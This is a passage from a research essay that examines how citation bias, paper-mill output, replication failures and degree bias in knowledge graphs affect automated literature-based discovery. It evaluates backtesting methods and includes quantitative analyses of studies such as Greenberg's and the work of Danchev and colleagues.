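A better example involves no AI. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had stated the claim, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

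Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that addressed the claim, and recorded every citation they gave for it. Ten contained the key experimental data. Four of the ten supported the claim, but all came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The remaining seven patients had five affected fibres or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands.

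The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received 6%. No one published a rebuttal of the critical data, but authors didn't cite them, even those at the laboratory that had produced the four supportive papers and two of the critical ones.

Review articles then multiplied the apparent support. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to the next. If a paper cites three reviews and each review cites four experiments, there are 12 paths. By 2007, 636 supportive citations had produced 220,553 supportive paths, compared with 28 critical paths. Four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data, lay on 95% of all paths.

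Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One early paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations given in support of this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not mention timing. Greenberg also obtained nine grant applications that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained biased citation or invented support. One used the supposedly early build-up of amyloid to justify its proposed research.

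To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities" by a measure like those search engines use to rank web pages. So selective citation was enough to explain why hardly anyone noticed them.

The study covers one claim in one disease, and its counts depend on how Greenberg read each sentence, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. It doesn't test whether the claim is true. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues later disputed the order of events, putting inflammation before degeneration, in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (2015).

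This literature could mislead a program, but whether the program repeats the error or catches it depends on how it searches. Because hundreds of papers link beta amyloid to inclusion body myositis, the ABC model would propose a drug that lowers beta amyloid as a treatment. A system that ranks papers by citations would probably retrieve the four supportive experiments and miss the six critical ones. A system that read all 242 papers would find the critical ones too, since all six were in PubMed.

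### Mass-produced papers from a health survey

The other main evidence concerns new papers. NHANES is a US government survey that collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from roughly 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages make it quick to analyse. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition, such as vitamin C intake to depression. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

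Anyone who tests enough factors will find some that appear related to depression by luck. Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers on depression, each of which reported a statistically significant association, and asked how many would survive a correction for multiple testing. The method they chose, Benjamini–Yekutieli, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets its limit. The limit for the k-th smallest is

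0.05 × k ÷ (28 × 3.93)

where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28. The 13th smallest p-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059, and none of the larger ones met theirs. So 13 associations survived and 15 did not.

That result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction omits the factor of 3.93, and all 28 associations would pass it because their p-values were all below 0.05. But 28 counts only the tests that led to papers. If researchers had tried 110 factors and published the 28 that worked, the common correction would leave the same 13 associations. Since the latest survey has more than 700 variables, 110 doesn't seem excessive. The p-values also look suspicious. Thirteen of them lie between 0.02 and 0.05, whereas we would expect only about four if all the effects were real and each study had 80% power.

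Suchak and colleagues also found signs that researchers used data selectively. Fourteen of the papers concerned an index of inflammation, and ten of those left out some years of available data. Two of the ten linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020.

Correcting for multiple testing does not remove confounding. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, discuss three papers that use the NHANES survey to link low vitamin D to depression. In a more thorough analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and reliable access to food. The three simpler papers together had 30 citations and the more thorough one had 2, so a program that weighs evidence by number of papers or citations would get the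 wrong answer.

Maupin and colleagues also counted 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's analysis, with the same factor, condition and national population. Twelve appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024. In a single year, six papers reported a link between the same "oxidative balance score" and chronic kidney disease. All six draw on one survey, but they could look like six replications in a knowledge graph.

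The pattern extends well beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets and identified nine with signs of exploitation by paper mills, which are businesses that produce papers for sale. In 2025, researchers published 23,005 papers using those nine datasets, 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. One of the nine is CDC WONDER, a collection of US public health data. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues report in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns* that the number of papers using it rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. They read a random sample of 40 and found that all of them used the same statistical method and had nearly identical paragraphs about limitations, though their author lists were completely different.

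It is less clear how much of this AI caused. The studies infer its role mainly from timing, which doesn't fit perfectly. Single-factor NHANES papers had already jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Free software and paper mills probably started the growth, and language models then made such papers easier to produce. In their study of redundant papers, Maupin and colleagues used language models to rewrite three sets of published papers as "new" manuscripts. Each took about two hours, and all three stayed below a leading plagiarism checker's warning thresholds.

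Not all the extra papers are wrong. Suchak and colleagues point out that many associations remained significant after correction and are of scientific interest. But a literature can be misleading even if few of its papers are false, when weak findings are repeated much more often than careful ones.

### People make the same mistakes, and machines can help find them

One reply is that humans commit all of these faults too. People wrote all 242 papers in Greenberg's network. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop admits to a similar lapse. She used to cite three twin studies showing a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, when she gave talks, she omitted a fourth study with very different results, though she knew it well and had collaborated with its authors.

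People also keep citing retracted papers. *Post retraction citations in context* examines citations of a 2010 paper on beta amyloid that its authors retracted in 2014. Most of the 33 later citations that the researchers could read in context were positive. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite a group of nearly 2,000 papers connected to a suspected paper mill.

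This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI introduces a wholly new kind of error, but it doesn't address Chauhan's point about speed. Bishop's omission affected a few talks, while a widely used system could make the same omission for thousands of researchers at once. However, a machine can also check papers faster than people can.

The clearest example is an audit of references published in *The Lancet*. Its lead author, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, says in an interview in 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he began it after an AI tool added an invented reference to his own article and he failed to notice. His team built a system that checked more than 97 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, using a language model for part of the screening. The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. AI probably caused much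 of that rise, but measuring it also required automation, because nobody could have checked that many references by hand.

Lacsina's *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* describes another tool, which flagged a quarter of a million cancer studies for features associated with paper mills, though a flag doesn't prove that a study is fake. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which each claim links to the claims and data behind it, so that software could follow a chain of citations back to an experiment, which Greenberg had to do by reading.

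The publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026) in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, reports that Frontiers rejected over 12,000 simple analyses of public data in a year, more than 3,000 of them from NHANES. Some of this work may move elsewhere, and the researchers who studied CDC WONDER suspect that such restrictions contributed to the 2025 surge in studies using it. Other journals ask authors to justify their use of open data on a checklist, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can fill in the checklist too.

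Errors that are found quickly may also go uncorrected. When Topaz's team published its audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had received no correction or retraction. An AI scientist system could run such checks itself and give less weight to the papers that fail, without waiting for the journals to act.

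## The view that the literature's bias can be measured and corrected

James Evans and Andrey Rzhetsky of the University of Chicago, with several colleagues, accept much of what the critics say about published papers but are more hopeful. They treat a published claim as a noisy measurement. A claim from an unreliable kind of source is still useful if we know how unreliable that kind of source is, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is useful to someone who knows about the error. A program could then weight each link accordingly instead of trusting every link equally.

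To estimate the error, they needed measurements of the same facts that no journal had filtered. They got them from laboratory robots.

### Published claims against robotic experiments

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, started with a database whose curators read papers and record what drugs and other chemicals do to genes. Each claim is that a drug increases or decreases a gene's expression (how much messenger RNA cells make from it). They compared these claims with data from LINCS L1000, a program funded by the US National Institutes of Health in which robots treated human cells with thousands of compounds and measured how genes responded. The two sources overlapped on 51,292 drug-gene claims, drawn from 3,363 papers.

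The robots tested a typical drug-gene pair 49 times, across different cell types, doses and durations. Each test produced a z-score, which is positive if expression rose and negative if it fell. Danchev and colleagues combined the k scores for a pair into one:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) ÷ √k

They counted a claim as replicated if Z had the sign the paper claimed. Some signs will match by chance, especially if increases are more common than decreases in both sources, so they also shuffled the robotic results among the claims 100,000 times to see how often signs matched by chance.

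The direction matched for 55.6% of the claims, compared with 50.3% by chance. For 41% of the pairs, the robots found an effect that was consistent across conditions, and the match rate for those pairs was 60.4%. For the other pairs it was 52.2%, barely better than chance.

About 93% of the published findings supported the claimed direction, partly because 89% of the claims were based on only one paper each, so there was no other paper to contradict them.

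These match rates are a problem for the ABC model, which usually needs the direction of both links. A chain of two links has the right direction when both links are right or both are wrong. If each link is right 60.4% of the time, the chain is right only 52% of the time (0.604² + 0.396²). This calculation assumes that the robots' results are always correct, which they aren't, but the chain's accuracy is still low under the more favorable assumptions discussed below.

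### More papers and more independent ones

Danchev and colleagues then asked which claims do better. Their measure is

relative replication increase = (observed match rate − chance match rate) ÷ chance match rate

They sorted the claims by how strongly the literature supported them and calculated the increase for the pairs where the robots found a consistent effect.

| Support in the literature | Claims | Supporting papers, on average | Relative replication increase (95% confidence interval) |
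|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 325 | 6.9 | 45.5% (21.8 to 74.2) |
| High | 1,083 | 3.3 | 34.5% (20.2 to 50.3) |
| Moderate | 3,743 | 2 | 16.2% (9.8 to 22.9) |
| Low | 46,064 | 1 | 19.0% (16.9 to 21.2) |

Two papers were no better than one, and the improvement began at about three. The intervals for the top two groups are wide, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

The 19.0% means that weakly supported claims matched 19% more often than chance, not that 19% of them replicated. About 60% of them matched. But if every claim is either correct or a pure guess, guesses match half the time, and the robots make no errors, then the relative replication increase equals the share of claims that are correct. In that case, 19% of the weakly supported claims would be correct and the other 81% would be guesses.

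Several papers supporting the same claim are weaker evidence if the same people wrote them. For 2,493 claims with several papers and a consistent effect in robotic experiments, Danchev and colleagues scored how independent the papers' authors were. For each pair of papers, they divided the number of shared authors by the number of distinct authors. They then averaged the results over all pairs and subtracted that average from 1. If a claim has two papers with five authors each and two in common, there are eight distinct authors, so the overlap is 0.25 and the independence is 0.75. They scored the independence of methods and cited references in the same way.

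The odds of a match were 6.3 times as high for claims with the most independent authors as for those with the least (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.8). The odds ratio was also 6.3 for independent methods, and 5.5 for independent references. At a ratio of 6.3, if a claim at the bottom of the scale had a 50% chance of matching, one at the top would have an 86% chance. The three ratios can't be multiplied together, because teams that share authors also tend to share methods and references. When Danchev and colleagues put all the predictors into one model, most of the predictive power came from the amount of support for a claim and how far a few authors dominated the work on it.

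When a centralized group had written all the papers supporting a claim, the claim had about the same predicted chance of matching as a single-paper claim, even if there were many papers. Pairs of papers with a shared author agreed on the direction 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs without one. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that the claim is right. The muscle-disease literature that Greenberg studied, where one laboratory produced all four supportive experiments, seems to be an example of this general pattern.

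Whether independent teams make claims more reliable is less clear. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, suggested that outside laboratories may be more interested in repeating results that hold widely. Evans replied that outside laboratories could hardly know in advance which claims were right, and that it was more likely that laboratories were refusing to publish results that contradicted their own. Danchev added that if a group's unrepeated claims were merely fragile, its own papers should contradict one another, but they almost never do.

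Their data give Gelman some support, though. Claims that eventually gained high or very high support matched the robots' results 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims that stayed at one paper. Later papers rarely reversed a claim's direction, so the first papers on the well-supported claims already matched about 72% of the time. Repetition therefore seems to have picked out claims that were already right more than it corrected wrong ones. Independent support predicts a match either way, so a program can use it to rank hypotheses, but a funder deciding whether to pay for more independent teams would need to know why it does.

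### Giving each claim a weight

In *Detecting signal from science*, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020) built a program that reads papers and estimates the direction of one gene's effect on another.

First, two text-reading systems, GeneWays and Literome, extracted statements such as "gene A inhibits gene B" from abstracts. Verbs like "activate" counted as positive and verbs like "inhibit" as negative. Belikov and colleagues used only abstracts because statements elsewhere in a paper often repeat someone else's finding. About 95% of GeneWays' extractions are accurate, but only about 25% of Literome's are, so many of the claims Literome extracted do not appear in any paper.

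The second step is to compare the claims with L1000 experiments, in which researchers forced cells to overproduce one gene's product and measured the activity of other genes. Belikov and colleagues classified each gene pair as an increase, a decrease or neutral. They chose the cut-offs partly based on the literature's claims about the pairs, which could make the literature look more accurate than it is, but they report similar results with fixed cut-offs.

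Next, the program calculates features of each claim. Some describe how the claim fits with what was already known, such as the size of the cluster of related interactions around it. Others describe its support:

- how many years researchers have studied the interaction
- how many separate research communities have published on it
- what share of the papers comes from one community
- how much the papers overlap in authors, institutions and references

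A model learns from these features to estimate c, the probability that a claim has the direction right. A large surrounding cluster and many separate communities raised c, and overlap lowered it. Journal prestige and university ranking did not help. Danchev and colleagues, however, found that claims in prominent journals matched more often, so prestige is probably not a dependable guide.

The last step combines the claims using Bayes' rule. The program starts with even odds that gene A increases or decreases gene B. Each paper reporting an increase multiplies the odds by c ÷ (1 − c), and each paper reporting a decrease divides them by the same quantity. Suppose two papers from separate communities report an increase, each with c = 0.7, and three overlapping papers report a decrease, each with c = 0.55. The odds of an increase are

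(0.7 ÷ 0.3)² ÷ (0.55 ÷ 0.45)³ ≈ 5.44 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 3.0

or a probability of 75%. A program that counted papers would have chosen a decrease by three votes to two.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the papers' errors are independent once the features are known. That assumption fails in the cases that most need correcting. If 20 papers repeat one another and each has a c of only 0.55, the formula still gives odds of 55 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Giving each paper less weight only increases the number of repeated papers needed to produce false certainty.

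### How well the weights work

Belikov and colleagues report their results as AUCs (areas under the curve). Here, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct claim a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the model predicts | GeneWays | Literome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one gene affects the other at all | 0.58 | 0.54 |
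| Whether a published claim has the direction right | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The direction of the effect, after combining claims | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The second row is a success, since the program recognized unreliable claims about gene pairs it had not seen in training. But the result covers only pairs for which the robots found a clear effect (580 of about 6,800 for GeneWays and 1,090 of about 25,400 for Literome).

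The first row matters more for generating hypotheses, because link prediction involves judging whether an effect exists before anyone has reported its direction. The models did only slightly better than chance on this task. The most useful feature was the number of other genes that the first gene was reported to affect. Attention bias is therefore only partly error, since some famous genes do influence many others, but fame alone is a poor guide to which ones.

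The raw literature was even less informative. The correlation between papers' claims and the robots' measurements was 0.05 across all the GeneWays pairs and 0.21 for the 215 pairs with the most claims. Belikov and colleagues observe that researchers are more likely to publish the hundredth paper on a popular claim than the second paper on an unpopular one, although that second paper would teach us more.

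In *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist*, a 2022 commentary on this work, Amaral thinks its main lesson may be about how people do science. Amaral, who had also reviewed the study by Danchev and colleagues, suggests measures such as capping the funding that one researcher can control. Such measures would improve future papers, but a program still has to work with existing ones.

Other attempts to predict replication by machine have been less successful. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems that used methods such as knowledge graphs and simulated prediction markets. The distribution of their scores roughly resembled that of human experts' judgments, but the systems could not tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones. The developers designed them to predict what experts would say and had few replication results, whereas Belikov and colleagues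 trained on thousands of claims matched to experiments. So the failure suggests that Belikov and colleagues' method needs plenty of experimental data, which most fields lack, but it doesn't refute the method.

### What happens when people repeat the studies

Replication projects test published claims more directly, by repeating the original study as closely as possible. The psychology project behind Chauhan's null result gap replicated 36% of its studies. Danchev and colleagues cite two earlier checks of preclinical drug research, which confirmed 11% and 25% of findings. The 11% figure comes from Begley and Ellis, who reported in 2012 that scientists at the drug company Amgen had confirmed six of 53 landmark cancer studies.

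These checks were small, and the companies chose studies that mattered to their own drug programs. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was more open because it published its plans in advance. It set out to repeat key experiments from 50 papers published between 2010 and 2012, according to *Registered report* (Kandela and Zervantonakis, 2015), the plan for one of those papers.

The largest recent project is SCORE, which The New York Times (2026) says grew to include 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the project's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Most attempts had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Counting by paper, the success rate was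 49%. They describe this as consistent with earlier large projects in the social sciences, and note similar results in preclinical cancer biology.

In SCORE, the share of papers that replicated also depended heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, so the original result counts toward its own replication. The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Many of the claims were therefore right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size, and a knowledge graph that records only "A affects B" would miss that.

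The same project found that 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. Together with the 49% success rate, this implies a null result gap of about 0.40, smaller than Chauhan's 0.56. The 90% and 49% figures come from the same set of journals.

Of the 175 SCORE claims for which the replication found a significant effect in either direction, 86% had an effect in the original direction. The equivalent figure for drug-gene claims, based on the robotic L1000 experiments, was 60%. Part of the difference probably reflects changed conditions rather than mistakes in the papers, because SCORE used the original materials where it could, while the L1000 experiments used their own cells and doses. Biology may also be less reliable than social science.

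### If the robots are wrong

The main objection to this work is that the analysis seems to assume the L1000 data are true. Reviewers raised it in the peer review published with *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. Danchev and colleagues replied that the data must be unaffected by the social ties between laboratories but need not be free of error.

This is a good defence of their comparisons between groups of claims. Random errors by the robots push every match rate towards 50%, which would shrink the measured advantage of independent teams rather than create it. A problem remains if the robots are more accurate for drugs with large, obvious effects, since those drugs may also attract more teams.

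The defence doesn't work for the overall rate. Let a be the probability that the robots have the direction right and c the probability that the paper does. If their errors are independent, the match rate is

m = ½ + 2(a − ½)(c − ½)

Single-paper claims matched the robots' results about 60% of the time. The papers are right 60% of the time if the robots are always right, 67% if the robots are right 80% of the time, and 75% if the robots are right 70% of the time. A low match rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the errors are in the papers or in the robots' results.

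We can narrow the range a little. Under this formula, if the robots are right more than half the time, their match rate with any set of claims can't exceed their accuracy. They matched the well-supported claims 72% of the time, so they must have been right at least that often. If they were equally accurate for single-paper claims, between 60% and 73% of those claims have the right direction. At 73%, the earlier two-link chain would have the right direction 61% of the time instead of 52%.

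*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a different robot, Eve. The researchers used software to extract about 36,000 statements about drugs and gene expression from breast cancer papers. They chose 74 medically important ones and tested them on Eve, with two teams and two breast cancer cell lines. They found a significant change for 43 statements. The change was in the published direction for 22 of these and in the opposite direction for about a dozen. Counting only these two groups, the match rate is again a little over 60%.

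Roper and colleagues stress that a failed test does not necessarily mean the paper is wrong. Cell lines change over time and between laboratories, protocols differ, and some papers measured protein where Eve measured messenger RNA. Eve could also make mistakes.

Successful tests also need careful interpretation. In two cases, the software misread a paper, and Eve's experiments confirmed a statement the paper had never made. Roper and colleagues count these as lucky discoveries, and they may be right. But a test that checks only whether expression went up or down will confirm many statements by chance, so it needs a baseline like the one Danchev and colleagues got by shuffling.

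### How to find out how often published links are true

The formula has two unknowns and one observation, so a third measurement would solve it. Suppose a second robotic system tested the same drug-gene pairs. There would then be three match rates: papers against the first system (m₁), papers against the second (m₂), and the two systems against each other (m₃). The accuracy of the papers follows from

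(c − ½)² = (m₁ − ½)(m₂ − ½) ÷ 2(m₃ − ½)

For example, if the papers matched the two systems 60% and 62% of the time, and the systems matched each other 70% of the time, the papers would have the right direction about 67% of the time. The method requires all three sets of errors to be independent. If both systems used the same unusual cell lines, their shared errors would make them agree more often, and the method would underestimate the papers' accuracy.

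The third measurement has to come from people who commit in advance to reporting every result, not from other published papers. Published results from teams with no authors in common agreed 88.9% of the time, which by the same reasoning would make each paper right about 94% of the time. But a team that gets a contradictory result may never publish it, so disagreements can be missing from the count.

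They also need a random sample of published links. Roper and colleagues chose statements of special medical interest, and SCORE's researchers could repeat only studies for which they had the data or the expertise. A random sample of 1,000 links would estimate the match rate to within about three percentage points. Roper and colleagues estimate that automated testing of all their statements would cost about $278 per statement, so testing 1,000 links would cost roughly $280,000. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent $52,574 per completed paper, though that paid for repeating each paper's main results by hand.

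Ideally, researchers would test each link twice, once under the paper's own conditions and once under different ones. The first test shows whether the paper was right. The second is more relevant to AI-generated hypotheses, which combine links that different teams found in different cells, animals or patients. If a link holds in only one of these settings, a hypothesis that relies on it in another may fail.

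## What a backtest against later papers measures

Most fields have no robots that can test thousands of hypotheses, so developers usually score their programs against published papers instead. The two standard methods are to check whether a program recovers a few well-known discoveries and to run a backtest, also called time-slicing. In a backtest, the program receives only papers from before a cut-off date, and developers count how many of its hypotheses appear in later papers.

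Supporters treat a good score as evidence that a program finds true hypotheses. Critics think it may show only that the program can predict what scientists will study and publish.

### Recovering known discoveries

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt report in *Evaluation of Literature-based Discovery Systems* that many researchers declared success if one of their program's hypotheses matched one of Swanson's. The usual list of discoveries to match still has only seven entries. Even if a program recovered all seven, its true success rate could be as low as 59% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Two of the seven, estrogen and indomethacin for Alzheimer's disease, have done poorly or inconclusively in trials. The score also doesn't reflect how many other hypotheses the program generated, so a program that linked everything to everything would pass.

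Developers also know the answers in advance. *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block and colleagues, 2007) argues that this knowledge helped two attempts to rediscover the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. In 1996, Gordon and Lindsay picked blood viscosity as their linking term, although it was not first on their lists and there were many others to pick from. In 2001, Weeber and colleagues started from the three linking terms that Swanson had already found. Neither attempt shows that the program would have led anyone to fish oil without that knowledge.

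A program can recover a discovery through irrelevant terms. In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) describe a version of their program that connected fish oil to Raynaud's through just two terms, "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". When they filtered out unhelpful types of concept, both terms disappeared, and the program failed the test even though the filter had improved it.

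### A backtest with a 2005 cut-off

Preiss and Stevenson also ran a large backtest. They gave the program every PubMed abstract up to the end of 2005. Software called SemRep extracted relations such as "drug X treats disease Y", and the program used the ABC model to propose new pairs. For the answer key, they extracted relations from papers published between 2006 and 2015 and removed any pair that had appeared earlier, which left 1,193,495 new pairs.

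Their best filter dropped a link whenever both of its concepts had very many other links. With this filter, the program proposed 131,199,050 pairs, and 213,193 of them were in the answer key:

precision = 213,193 ÷ 131,199,050 ≈ 0.16%

recall = 213,193 ÷ 1,193,495 ≈ 17.9%

So about one proposal in 615 appeared in a later paper, and the program missed more than four-fifths of the new pairs.

| Version of the program | Pairs proposed | Found later | Precision | Recall |
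|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged, no other filter | 1,049,250,170 | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44.1% |
| Unhelpful types of concept removed | 386,952,997 | 268,327 | 0.07% | 22.5% |
| Links between highly connected concepts also removed | 131,199,050 | 213,193 | 0.16% | 17.9% |
| Same filters, with one or two linking concepts | 1,085,230,979 | 227,998 | 0.02% | 19.1% |

The last row shows how quickly the hit rate falls as chains get longer. Allowing a second linking concept added 954 million pairs but only 14,805 hits, or about one hit per 64,000 pairs.

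Whether 0.16% is a good result depends on how often random guesses would be right. Preiss and Stevenson report an average of 2,232 proposals per concept, which implies about 59,000 concepts and 1.7 billion possible pairs. Even if all the new pairs were among these, a random guess would be right at most 0.07% of the time. The program did at least twice as well as that, though the comparison doesn't adjust for how famous the concepts are.

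Under the four verdicts set out earlier, most of the other 99.84% of proposals count as untested rather than false. Preiss and Stevenson point out that some may be true but not yet discovered, and others may be too obvious to publish.

### Hits that aren't discoveries

Moreau (2023) argues in *Literature-based discovery* that the field is "built on sand" because it lacks a proper method of evaluation. Backtests solve the problem of small samples, since almost every concept appears alongside new ones over time. But when developers count every new co-occurrence as a discovery, most of the pairs they test against are noise. For example, Ebola virus appears with professional burnout in the literature, and Alzheimer's disease appears with "elderly". A program that predicts such pairs scores higher without having generated a useful hypothesis.

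Preiss and Stevenson used extracted relations instead of co-occurrences, which removes some of this noise, but extraction still produces statements like "the Russian Federation is a country". The answer key also depends heavily on the extraction software. Preiss and colleagues applied three extraction tools to the same later papers. The key contained 1,964,016 pairs when they accepted any pair found by at least one tool, and 4,106 when they required all three to agree.

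The choice of key can also change which program scores higher. Preiss (2023), in *Avoiding background knowledge*, compared two versions of a program on COVID-19 papers. One version used every relation in the abstracts, and the other used only those a classifier had marked as a paper's new contribution. The table gives the precision of each.

| Answer key | Every relation (11,736,755 proposals) | New contributions only (12,512 proposals) |
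|---|---|---|
| All later PubMed abstracts | 0.777% | 0.408% |
| Later COVID-19 abstracts | 0.183% | 0.304% |
| New contributions in later COVID-19 papers | 0.004% | 0.040% |

Preiss suggests that ordinary backtests reward background knowledge, such as a link between "at home" and "cancer patient". This is plausible, but the last row is weak evidence for it. A precision of 0.040% on 12,512 proposals means only five hits, and the same classifier selected both the program's input and the answers it was scored against.

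A backtest can count even a link between a drug and a disease as a hit for the wrong reason. *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* (Kostoff, 2008) discusses a program that ranked the antipsychotic chlorpromazine highly as a treatment for an enlarged heart. The program's developers found that the drug reduced the enlargement in mice, but chlorpromazine has a long record of harming the heart. A backtest that counts co-occurrences would treat a later paper warning heart patients against the drug as a success.

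### Hits that were already known

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt backtested their program LitLinker by giving it papers published before 2004 and scoring its predictions against papers published from January 2004 to September 2005. Its precision reached about 6% for Alzheimer's disease, 2.5% for migraine and 7.5% for schizophrenia. They described one successful prediction for each disease in detail.

Kostoff and colleagues report that none of the three predictions was new. Kostoff found several references from before 2004 for the Alzheimer's and migraine predictions, and an earlier patent for the schizophrenia prediction. Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz (2007) defended their work in *Response to "Validating discovery in literature-based discovery"*, objecting, according to Kostoff and colleagues, that searching patents was too harsh a check on programs that read only papers. The objection is reasonable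 if the aim is to compare programs, but a hypothesis found in an earlier patent is still already known. Excluding patents would also have changed the result only for the schizophrenia prediction.

This probably happened because LitLinker used index terms, which staff assign to each paper from a fixed list. If an indexer leaves out a drug that the abstract mentions, the drug and the disease look unlinked until a later paper receives both terms. The backtest then counts an old finding as a successful prediction. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but developers presumably choose their better examples to describe in detail.

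Kostoff and colleagues doubt that even the fish-oil hypothesis was entirely new. A 1984 paper was titled "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease", and doctors commonly class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. If they are right, the field's favourite benchmark tests a rather small inference from earlier work. Kostoff was promoting a rival method, which he and his colleagues say produced about 130 potential discoveries for Raynaud's alone. They checked those against earlier work, which tests whether the discoveries are new but not whether they are true.

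### Famous genes are easy to predict

Attention bias raises scores because much-studied concepts keep gaining links. Suppose a graph has one million edges between genes and diseases. If we reconnected the edges at random but let every gene and disease keep its number of edges, the expected number of edges between a gene with u edges and a disease with v edges would be about

u × v ÷ 1,000,000

For a disease with 200 edges, this is 0.1 for a gene with 500 edges and 0.001 for a gene with 5. If new edges follow the same pattern, a program that always proposes the famous gene will be right 100 times as often as one that proposes the obscure gene, even though it uses no information about the disease's biology.

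Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measure this effect by shuffling. Their program picks two edges at random, say gene A–disease B and gene C–disease D, and swaps the ends to make A–D and C–B. It skips the swap if either new edge already exists. After enough swaps, most of the original connections are gone, but every node has as many edges as before. They repeat this to make many shuffled networks and record how often each pair is connected. They call this fraction the edge prior, and approximate it for a network of m edges as

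P = uv ÷ √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

The formula gives 0.0996 and 0.0010 for the two genes above. Unlike the simple product, it can't exceed 1.

Zietz and colleagues then used the edge prior to reconstruct 20 networks from Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph. It reached an AUC of at least 0.95 in 17 of them (0.5 is chance). When they hid 30% of the edges and tried to predict them from the rest, its AUC still exceeded 0.9 in 14 networks. A developer who reports an AUC of 0.9 on such a network, without comparing it to shuffled networks, may have shown only that some nodes have many edges.

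The result changed when Zietz and colleagues tested the edge prior against systematic experiments. They computed the prior from a network of protein interactions that draws on published papers, then used it to predict the interactions those experiments found. The AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. For links between genes and the proteins that switch them on or off, it was 0.59. The number of edges a protein has in the literature was therefore a poor guide to what it interacts with. That isn't true of every kind of link, since Belikov and colleagues found that genes with many reported targets were somewhat more likely to have real effects.

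Biologists had run into the same problem with "guilt by association", the principle that a gene probably shares the functions of the genes it is linked to. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, tested a program that predicts gene functions from protein interactions. It scored an average AUC of 0.70, while ranking genes by their number of interactions, and using the same ranking for every function, scored 0.63. About two-thirds of the improvement over chance (0.50) therefore required no information about which genes were linked to which.

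They also ranked genes by how many functions biologists had already recorded for them. For each of four diseases, this one list predicted the genes involved better than the program did.

| Disease | One list for every disease (AUC) | Program using protein interactions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.78 | 0.74 |
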